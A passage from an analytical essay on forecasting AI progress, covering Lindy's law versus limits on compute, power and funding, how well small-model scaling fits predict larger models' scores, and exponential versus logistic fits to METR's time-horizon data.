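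Ord's analysis explains how both could be right. If you guessed once in each year of everyone's life that their remaining years would equal their current age, half the guesses would be too high and half too low. This holds whatever the pattern of lifespans, so success across a large mixed group is weak evidence that the rule is accurate for an individual whose age you know. AI forecasters want to know about one particular trend, and they know roughly how old it is.

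They also need to decide when the trend began. Alexander admits that starting in 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and says that the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed shape. If the April 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's capabilities index counts as a change of shape, the trend was only 25 months old in May 2026, and the chance that it ends within two years is 49%. If the trend is instead dated from 2012, when deep neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the chance is 13%.

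Caves accepts Gott's rule in one situation, as the best guess about something with no identifiable time scale. The rule follows from a prior density proportional to 1/T², where T is the total duration, and this prior suits such cases. Alexander likewise recommends Lindy's law only to people who know nothing about the process, so the two agree more than their conclusions suggest. They still disagree about how often people are that ignorant. Caves thinks relevant time scales are easy to find for most human activities.

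Caves gives the example of the Chicago Cubs baseball team, which in 2008 had not won the World Series since 1908. Gott's rule gave an even chance that the Cubs would go another 99 years without winning, but they won in 2016. If each of the 30 teams had an equal chance every year, the probability of going 99 years without a win would be only 3.5%. That assumption is also crude, but it uses common knowledge about baseball.

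### The answer depends on the axis

Ord notes that Lindy's law can apply to quantities other than time, such as house numbers on a street. For AI, an obvious alternative is compute. If researchers have seen a trend hold from 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, they can ask how likely it is to end within the next factor of ten of compute.

The chance that the trend ends before compute grows another tenfold is 17% if we measure the trend's age in orders of magnitude, but 90% if we measure it in FLOP. In orders of magnitude, the trend has lasted five and would have to last one more, so the chance that it ends is 1 − 5/6. In FLOP, its age is almost exactly 10^23 and would have to reach 10^24, so the chance is 1 − 1/10.

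Both calculations use the same rule, data and event. Converting years to months doesn't affect a forecast from Lindy's law, because it multiplies the past and the future by the same number. Taking a logarithm changes the ratio between them, which changes the forecast.

Another problem with counting orders of magnitude is that a logarithmic axis has no natural zero. If the researchers had also tested tiny models trained with 10^15 FLOP, and these fitted the trend, the trend's age would be eight orders of magnitude, and the chance that it ends within the next factor of ten would be 11%.

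Alexander's 22% also depends on the unit used to measure the trend's age. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, seven years is about five orders of magnitude, so counting years gives nearly the same answers as counting orders of magnitude. But two more years would multiply compute by 25, so a forecaster who measured the trend's age in FLOP would give the trend a 96% chance of ending in that time.

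Loss has followed power laws across many orders of magnitude, which is a reason to use a logarithmic axis and treat each tenfold increase in compute like the last. A reason to use a linear axis is that chips and electricity cost money by the unit, and the next tenfold increase requires additional compute equal to nine times the largest run so far. Both arguments rely on knowing something about AI. A forecaster who knew nothing would have no reason to choose between 22% and 96%, so assuming ignorance doesn't produce a default forecast until someone decides whether to apply that assumption to compute or to its logarithm.

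### Forecasting from limits on inputs

One of Gott's own examples shows how much it helps to know the process. In May 1993 Bill Clinton had been US president for 127 days. Gott compared three 95% ranges for the time Clinton had left in office:

| Information used | Remaining days |
|---|---|
| Time in office so far | 3 to 4,953 |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 |
| Election rules and the past risks of defeat, death and resignation | 226 to 2,796 |

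Clinton left 2,795 days later, just inside the narrowest range. Gott accepts that such methods can be more precise than the rule based on age alone.

For AI, the equivalent is to ask what developers need in order to keep scaling, and how long each supply can keep up.

The leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the industry that supplies it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Developers can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it by about 2028, and their compute could then grow only as fast as the total.

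Developers have also scaled up by training for longer, and this will stop sooner. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Leading models should reach that length around 2027 (90% range 2025 to 2029). If runs then stopped lengthening, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

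Building the data centres also takes time. xAI finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but Epoch AI puts typical lead times for clusters of that size at one to two years and expects them to lengthen as projects grow. These lead times would slow scaling if investors waited for the results of one step before paying for the next. If a tenfold step took four years instead of two, growth would fall from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

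Growth in AI's electricity use shows little sign of slowing so far. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train leading models was doubling annually as of 2025, and that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. OpenAI expects its total capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the "low double digits" in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's yearly growth would slow from threefold to 2.5-fold. Because chips are also becoming more efficient, computing capacity would grow faster than power.

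Money may become a limit sooner. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. If it kept tripling its spending each year, it would spend more than $1 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need savings, borrowing or new investors to keep increasing their spending, so further growth would depend on how confident lenders and investors are in AI.

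There is less evidence about training text. A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that text is plausibly already a problem for models trained with 2026 levels of compute, and likely to be a serious one by 2028 to 2030. Alexander notes that researchers have kept finding new ways to generate training data, but he doesn't know how long they can continue.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, concluded that these inputs could all feasibly keep growing exponentially until 2030. It named a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. Automated AI research could instead speed up growth.

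These estimates give a forecaster dates to watch, which Lindy's law cannot provide. They also show that AI scaling has identifiable time scales of a few years, so it does not meet Caves's condition for using Gott's rule.

### What a compute slowdown would do to progress

A forecast of compute still needs a link to performance, and Whitfill and colleagues propose one for the time horizon. Their model works as follows:

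1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms.
2. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Better algorithms may become harder to find.
3. After a while, the algorithm factor therefore grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.
4. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the horizon must be a power law in training compute multiplied by the algorithm factor.

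The time horizon therefore grows at a rate proportional to compute's growth rate. If yearly compute growth slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold, its growth rate on a log scale would fall by 43%, and a seven-month doubling time for the time horizon would lengthen to about twelve months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

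As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with a similar slope in both families. But the trend levelled off somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't regard the result as decisive.

The model treats compute as the only bottleneck in research, so it leaves out the important possibility that AI systems could speed up research by doing the work of researchers. It allows for slower growth in compute, but it assumes that the relation between compute and the time horizon will keep its past form, so it does not account for a bend in that curve.

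### Will the next technique arrive?

People who expect scaling to continue until a named input runs short can plausibly explain some past reports of its end as temporary pauses. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it, which looked like a sign that scaling had failed. Transformer describes two temporary causes that observers proposed: companies needed time to build larger data centres, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. On this view, a pause is weak evidence about the long-term trend unless someone can identify a lasting limit.

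Others object to forecasting from inputs, because each technique levels off even when the inputs keep growing. The airspeed record, which Alexander also discusses, rose through several generations of engines, from propellers to jets. Each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stalled at about 3,500 km/h, when no one had enough reason to develop a successor. A smooth trend can therefore depend on new inventions arriving in time, and no one could have predicted those inventions by forecasting the supply of fuel or aluminium.

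There is some evidence that AI's newer techniques are harder to scale. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning yields much less improvement than scaling up pretraining or letting models reason for longer. Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten think that further progress will require continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, and that continual learning needs a different design from the start. Another commenter expects developers to put far more effort into finding new methods if scaling stalls, which would make them more likely to find a replacement when they need one.

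The long record of AI progress is little help in predicting whether a new technique will arrive in time to sustain a trend, because it contains few changes of technique. Reasoning models are the clearest case since 2019 of a new method replacing an older one as the source of much of AI's improvement. If that counts as one success in one trial, Laplace's rule gives a two-in-three chance that the next replacement will arrive in time. The 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that it will not is 95%.

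## How well do fits on small models predict larger ones?

Forecasters can test an extrapolation by fitting a curve to small models, predicting a larger model's performance and comparing the prediction with the result. In the published tests, loss has been predictable far beyond the scale of the models used for the fit. Scores on some tasks have been predictable once models begin to succeed at them, but predicting when they will begin to succeed is much harder.

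### Forecasts by OpenAI, Meta and Apple

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts OpenAI made for GPT-4. One was of the model's final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any early results from the run, and the final loss was very close to the forecast.

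The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−mean(log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute. The company left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and registered its predictions before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

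The formula only works for pass rates above zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI's success was therefore limited to problems that small models could already solve occasionally. The pass rate on a single problem could also fall with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

Meta used a two-step method for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains, it worked as follows:

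1. Meta trained small models with between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and fitted a line relating their compute to their loss on a benchmark's correct answers.
2. It then fitted a sigmoid relating that loss to accuracy, using the small models and the older Llama 2 models.

Training the full-sized model took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small run. The forecast only slightly underestimated the model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Meta's paper shows the forecast for only this benchmark, so it is weak evidence about how well the method works in general.

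The second step also required less extrapolation than the first. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens, which takes about 8×10^23 FLOP by the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. Meta had therefore observed how accuracy depends on loss in a model trained with about 1/45 of the final compute.

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and predicted scores directly from compute. Their formula resembles OpenAI's:

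−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the score on a scale from 0 to 1, adjusted so that guessing counts as 0. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, it replaces the score with its square root, so a score of 20% rises to 45%, then 67%, then 82%. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped and steepest at a score of 37%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to runs with up to 6×10^21 FLOP, then predicted held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, the school maths problems. A broken neural scaling law (BNSL) with one break had a larger average error of 2.5 points, but was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks. A longer version of the Apple formula, with separate terms for parameters and data, was off by 1.8 points on held-out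 runs, some of which used more text per parameter than any run in the fit.

These tests extrapolated over a much shorter range than OpenAI's or Meta's. For the main comparison, the researchers fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The formula can therefore extend a rise that has already begun, but it was not tested on predicting when a rise will start. Like the power law for loss, it cannot predict a reversal.

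Krajewski and colleagues argue that two-step methods are less accurate because the errors of both steps add up. Where the sigmoid is steep, a small error in the loss can change the predicted accuracy a lot. For example, if accuracy rises from 27% to 73% as the loss falls by 0.4, a loss forecast that is off by 0.05 shifts the predicted accuracy by about 6 points near the middle of the curve. Any error in the sigmoid adds to that.

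### Why only 39% of tasks followed a simple law

Laboratories choose which forecasts to publish, so their successes do not show how often forecasting works. Lourie and colleagues instead went through a whole collection of tasks. An earlier project by Gadre and colleagues had trained models of different sizes on well-known collections of web text and scored them on 46 tasks. For each task, Lourie and colleagues compared the score y with the model's loss x on a separate body of validation text, and looked for a close fit to a formula such as

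y = a·e^(cx) + b

This is a straight line if the horizontal axis shows e^(cx) instead of x. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- Inverse: the score got worse as the loss improved.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changed direction.
- Noisy: the score improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: there was no clear relation.
- Breakthrough: the score followed a sigmoid, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat start.

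The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another team might sort some of the tasks differently. Larger models did better on the noisy and breakthrough tasks, but a forecaster who had only the smaller models' results would have struggled to predict by how much.

#### Changing the validation text

Researchers who compare models trained on different text need to measure their losses on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice can decide which training text looks better. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection:

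| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code in 100 programming languages |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the best ending) | No difference | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA (answer questions in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The task scores are the same in both columns, and only the models' positions on the horizontal axis differ. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 very little. A model trained on RedPajama can then reach a given code loss while still fairly weak at other things, so a C4 model with the same code loss will tend to be better at them.

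#### Changing the test set-up

The researchers also compared results on ten tasks that a second project had used with 200 saved models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first project but followed a clean scaling law in the second. Scores on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the first project. The second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

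The projects used different prompts, architectures, question formats and numbers of worked examples, and for CommonsenseQA they also used different numbers of answer choices. The comparison shows that a trend may not carry over to a new set-up, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the prompt. Lourie and colleagues left out another test, SIQA, because the first project's software had contained wrong answers to its questions.

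### When every part of an answer must be right

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating the smaller models' performance cannot predict it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps in performance could be an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring, since scores that give credit for partial progress often improve smoothly on the same tasks.

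As with the ten-step problem earlier, an answer of ten tokens is entirely right with probability p^10 if each token is right with probability p. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss per token:

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss per token | p | Average right tokens out of ten | Whole answer right, p^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 44.9% | 4.5 | 0.03% |
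| 10 | 0.4 | 67.0% | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 8.2 | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 9.5 | 60.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 97.5% | 9.8 | 77.9% |

Across the same models, the number of correct tokens rises by less with each step, while the share of answers that are entirely correct barely changes at first and then rises quickly.

Taking the logarithm of the score removes the apparent jump. Since −log(p^10) is ten times the loss per token, its values are 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which fall as a power law in compute. OpenAI and Krajewski et al. both fitted this form. The example suggests why it can work for programming and maths problems, where one wrong step may make the whole answer wrong.

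The logarithm helps only if the test can detect rare successes. On a test of 200 questions, the smallest model in the table would most likely get none right. It would need about 3,000 questions to expect one success. An alternative to adding questions is to let the model try each question many times and count it as solved if any attempt works. With 1,000 independent attempts, the smallest model would have a 29% chance of solving a question. A model with only one attempt would need several hundred times as much compute to do as well.

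*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) treats the number of attempts as a setting forecasters can adjust to make pass rates more predictable. Krajewski and colleagues tested a formula that combines compute with the number of attempts on HumanEval. They fitted it to runs with less than 6×10^21 FLOP and up to 32 attempts, and its predictions for the remaining results were off by 2.8 points on average. Repeated attempts are of little use on multiple-choice tests because a model that guesses often enough will eventually be right.

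#### Jumps that remain

Some jumps in performance still appear when models are scored on a continuous measure. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and still saw a flat stretch followed by a rise on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Wu and Lo found that a continuous score smoothed the trend on a set of Persian questions, but that performance on MMLU and an arithmetic test still increased sharply.

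*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that training runs with different random starting points can split into two clusters, one in which the models have learned a skill and one in which they have not. The average over many models can then rise gradually even though each model changes abruptly.

Snell and colleagues also point out that many outcomes people care about are all-or-nothing. A program that is 90% correct may not run. A smooth measure is therefore useful for forecasting when AI systems will be able to write working programs only if it can be converted into the rate of complete successes.

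### When probability moves between wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, because a model's answer depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong choices as well as to the right one. In this invented example, the larger model gives the right answer a higher probability but gets the question wrong:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Wrong answer 3 | Loss on right answer | Result |
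|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 1.20 | Right |
| Larger model | 40% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.92 | Wrong |

The loss has improved, but accuracy on this question has dropped from 100% to 0%. To predict that drop, a forecaster would have to predict how the remaining 60% would be divided.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how strongly models' results on each question correlated with their training compute under different scoring methods. They used five model families and widely used multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when they divided this probability by the total for all the available choices,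 and fell further when they scored answers as simply right or wrong.

The Brier score, a smoother measure based on the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, was about as hard to predict as the relative probability of the right answer. Including the wrong answers in the calculation had already removed the information about compute.

These fluctuations do not simply cancel over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another has no effect unless one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, in which case it can change whether the model gets the question right. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong answer on each question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together with compute, which is somewhat encouraging, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability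 of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

Meta's forecast nevertheless came close on the same benchmark, ARC Challenge. Meta predicted the average score rather than individual questions, and it measured the relation between loss and accuracy instead of deriving it. That can work as long as larger models assign probability to the wrong answers in much the same way as the models in the fit did.

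When Wu and Lo ignored the wrong answers, two of their three main tests became easier to forecast from compute, but the resulting scores were less closely related to accuracy.

### How far the loss can be extrapolated

Small models can predict even the loss of larger ones poorly if researchers haven't trained the small models well. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie, Cho and two researchers at Meta, tests this by using the losses of models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. The researchers tried many random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) at each scale and fitted the scaling law to the best results.

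With 4 or 16 combinations at each scale, no law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Reducing the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error of the prediction by 98%. Details that researchers have long argued about, such as which parameters to count, made little difference.

Small models need a lot of tuning because good settings for them are rare. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four combinations therefore gives a 28% chance of finding one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Too little tuning makes small models look worse than they should, so the fitted curve will tend to be too steep and the forecast for large models too optimistic.

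Long extrapolations were unreliable even with careful tuning. One experiment compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. One version rescales the network's internal values before each processing step, and the other rescales them after. The "before" version did better at the sizes tested. When each version was fitted with its own loss floor, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and the "after" version took the lead. When both were fitted with a shared floor, the "before" version stayed ahead. The predicted reversal therefore depended on an assumption about the floors that could not be tested with the small models.

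The researchers preferred the "before" version, partly because it was ahead near the data, where the fits are most reliable, and partly because it was easier to tune. Others working with larger models had reached the same conclusion years earlier.

#### From loss to capability

Models trained on the same data fall along a single curve from loss to capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* checked this on a few tests easy enough for small models, including the easier half of ARC, and found that both versions of the transformer fell on the same curve.

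This is consistent with the 39% result, because a shared curve doesn't show what the score will be at a loss that no model has reached. The correspondence still helps developers choose between designs, since a design that needs less compute to reach any given loss reaches the matching capabilities with less compute too.

The correspondence no longer holds when the training data change. Developers therefore cannot use it to predict whether a new dataset will produce a more capable model, and it is a poor basis for comparing models from different years. Ivanov found that newer open models score higher at the same perplexity, as one would expect when developers keep changing their data and their later stages of training.

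### Fine-tuning as an early signal

When every existing model performs at chance, their scores contain no sign of a coming rise. Snell and colleagues looked for one by fine-tuning weak models, or training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so at a smaller scale, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. With less fine-tuning data, models need to be larger before they rise above chance.

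This gives a forecaster a series of starting points to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues describe the score with a flat line that turns into a rising one:

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, and E is the loss at which the score begins to rise. They then fit E to the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k·(log D)^α + c

To predict when ordinary models will begin to succeed, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

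They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using copies saved at different stages of training. The fit used only copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which performed at or near chance on all four tasks. They then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where the rise actually began. On every task, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value, the margin they had set for success.

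Snell and colleagues then removed the stronger copies from the fit to see how early the method would still have worked. The last column converts the extra compute into time, using Epoch AI's estimate that training compute for leading models grows fivefold a year:

| Task | Extra compute needed for the rise | Equivalent warning time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 10 months |
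| CoLA (judge whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5 months |

On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though an earlier and a later one succeeded, so some of these figures may partly reflect luck. The researchers contrast how far these forecasts extrapolated with the thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4's programming score, which started from models that already had some success.

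A margin of 0.1 in the loss can also mean a large difference in model size. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The method predicted that the score would begin to rise after the loss had fallen by another 0.15. They estimated that this would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check the forecast against Llama 3, because Meta trained it on different data.

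In one practical test, the method did correctly predict which of two versions of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, would start improving first on MMLU, using only the models with 3 billion parameters. The second version's scores begin to rise earlier. A developer could use such a forecast to choose training data without paying for large runs.

The four main tests all used tasks on which larger models were already known to succeed, so they don't show how often the method would predict a rise that never comes. Fine-tuning may also be less informative about tasks that combine many skills, such as the work of AI agents, and Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the point where the rise starts. Even a correct forecast gives only the start of the rise, and the formula doesn't include a later slowdown or reversal.

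### Splitting questions by difficulty

Opposing trends on easy and hard questions can keep the average score flat before it jumps, and Wu and Lo looked for a warning of the jump in those trends. The trends appear on individual MMLU questions in three Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order. When asked what is made from cacao seeds, the models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave the answer "chocolate" probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32%. On a harder question about how many problems a student can miss and still pass a test, they gave the right answer probabilities of 17%, 4% and 8%.

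Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the scale at which the jump begins:

1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups, according to how well these models do on them.
2. Score each model by the squared gap between 100% and the probability it gives to the right answer, relative to the available choices.
3. Fit one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, extend both to larger models, and average them.
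4. Convert the result into accuracy, using a straight line fitted to the same small models.

On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the jump in accuracy from models trained with less than about 3×10^22 FLOP, while a sigmoid fitted to overall accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the sigmoid gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration, which Slice-and-Sandwich captured. On a test of analogies, overall accuracy was falling slightly before the jump. The sigmoid predicted a flat line, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the upturn, though its forecast was somewhat too high. This is a rare example of a method predicting a reversal in the average score using only models from before the reversal.

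However, knowing the result helped Wu and Lo make these forecasts. They identified the start of each jump by hand, after seeing the larger models, and used it to decide which models to include. They fitted the hard group with a parabola, which always reverses direction once, and the easy group with a fifth-degree polynomial, because they had observed that scores in both groups eventually rise. Higher-degree polynomials gave poor forecasts. On MMLU, the fifth-degree fit also failed when they lowered the compute cut-off from about 3×10^22 to 2×10^22 FLOP. The experiments suggest that the smaller models' answers contained evidence of the coming jump, but not that a forecaster who had never seen the jump would have known how to interpret it.

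Some evidence suggests that the warning is specific to jumps. Wu and Lo did not find the opposing trends on three tests where scores improve steadily, including HellaSwag. But nine tests are too few to estimate how often the pattern would give a false alarm, and all nine were multiple-choice.

The warning also depends on access to the models' probabilities. When Wu and Lo measured only whether each answer was right, accuracy on the hardest questions fell to nearly zero and showed no clear upturn. A model can slowly become less confident in a wrong answer and still give it, so an outside forecaster who sees only the answers would miss the change.

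## What happened when rival curves were fitted to the progress of frontier models?

Researchers can test a forecast across model sizes immediately, but to test one across calendar time they have to wait for new models, which usually differ from the old ones in method as well as size. METR's time horizon is a well-documented case of a forecast across time. METR fitted an exponential to it in 2025, and three other researchers fitted a logistic curve to METR's results in early 2026. Developers have released enough models since then to check both curves.

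### From task results to a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, typically with about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.
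2. An AI system attempts the same tasks, usually several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve for the system's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

   p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The constant h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half. The constant β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR plots the logarithm of h against the release dates of the leading systems and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

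With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, a system would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The time the AI system itself takes doesn't matter. The curve in step 3 is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, but it describes one system's results on many tasks, so it can't show whether progress over the years is logistic.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they estimated o3's at around 110 minutes. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours after six and a half more doublings, in just under four years. Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

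They also compared the exponential with a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted much better. An appendix discusses a logistic curve and puts its inflection point far in the future but, as Ge and colleagues point out, gives no figures that would rule the logistic out. The fit could not have decided between the exponential and the logistic anyway, because early data cannot show where a distant ceiling lies.

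### A logistic with its inflection point in the past

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of METR's 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They then compared five curves by mean squared error, in squared minutes:

| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimized | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
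| Logistic | Error in minutes | 27.37 |
| METR's exponential | Error in the logarithm of the horizon | 339.93 |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | Likelihood of the task results | 203.69 |
| Base × reasoning, both splines (flexible curves) | Likelihood of the task results | 511.80 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | Likelihood of the task results | 2,874.67 |

The logistic's error is less than a tenth of the exponential's, but only the logistic was fitted to minimize the error in minutes, and it has three adjustable constants to the exponential's two. All the errors are also in-sample, meaning the researchers judged each curve on the points they had used to fit it. Ge and colleagues mention all of this and call the comparison unfair.

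Measuring the error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the few longest horizons. METR's original estimates were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a curve that is wrong by a factor of two at both adds about a thousand times as much squared error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as for GPT-4. The exponential's total squared error over all 15 models is equal to that of a single 71-minute miss. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so the measurements were too rough to choose between curves by their squared error in minutes.

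The logistic looks much worse on a log scale. A least-squares refit, using the published inflection date and METR's original horizons for eight of the 15 models, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 11 seconds, roughly 30 times too short, and GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second. These misses barely affect the errors in the table, since the one for GPT-4 adds less than 2 to the mean squared error.

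#### The ceiling, and the models that came next

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their logistic, but it is twice the curve's height at the inflection point. That point falls on 6 June 2025, between o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109, so the ceiling should be between 190 and 220 minutes. In the refit, it is about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published a week before Ge and colleagues' paper, estimates its horizon at 289 minutes on the original tasks. The interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, was too wide for Opus 4.5 alone to refute the ceiling.

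Claude Opus 4.6 followed within weeks, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By then METR had changed its tasks, which raised the estimates for recent models, by as much as 55% for GPT-5. Raising the logistic's ceiling by 55% too would put it at 5.4 hours, just above the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. These two models were stronger evidence against the logistic than Scott Alexander's objection in principle.

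The logistic curve failed as a forecast, though the paper that fitted it said it was not meant as one. The paper's stated goal was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and it called continued exponential growth plausible. But it also claimed that the data do "not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons". In-sample errors on 15 points are too little evidence for that stronger claim.

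*Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the stronger claim in its subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It also adds a call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts. That call is hard to dispute, and what happened to the logistic curve supports it.

#### Multiplying base models by reasoning

The paper's second model, which multiplies base ability by reasoning, has a better story behind it:

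horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability covers pretraining and later training that doesn't involve reasoning. The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. In the main version, both abilities follow logistic curves over time. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, which was then four months away.

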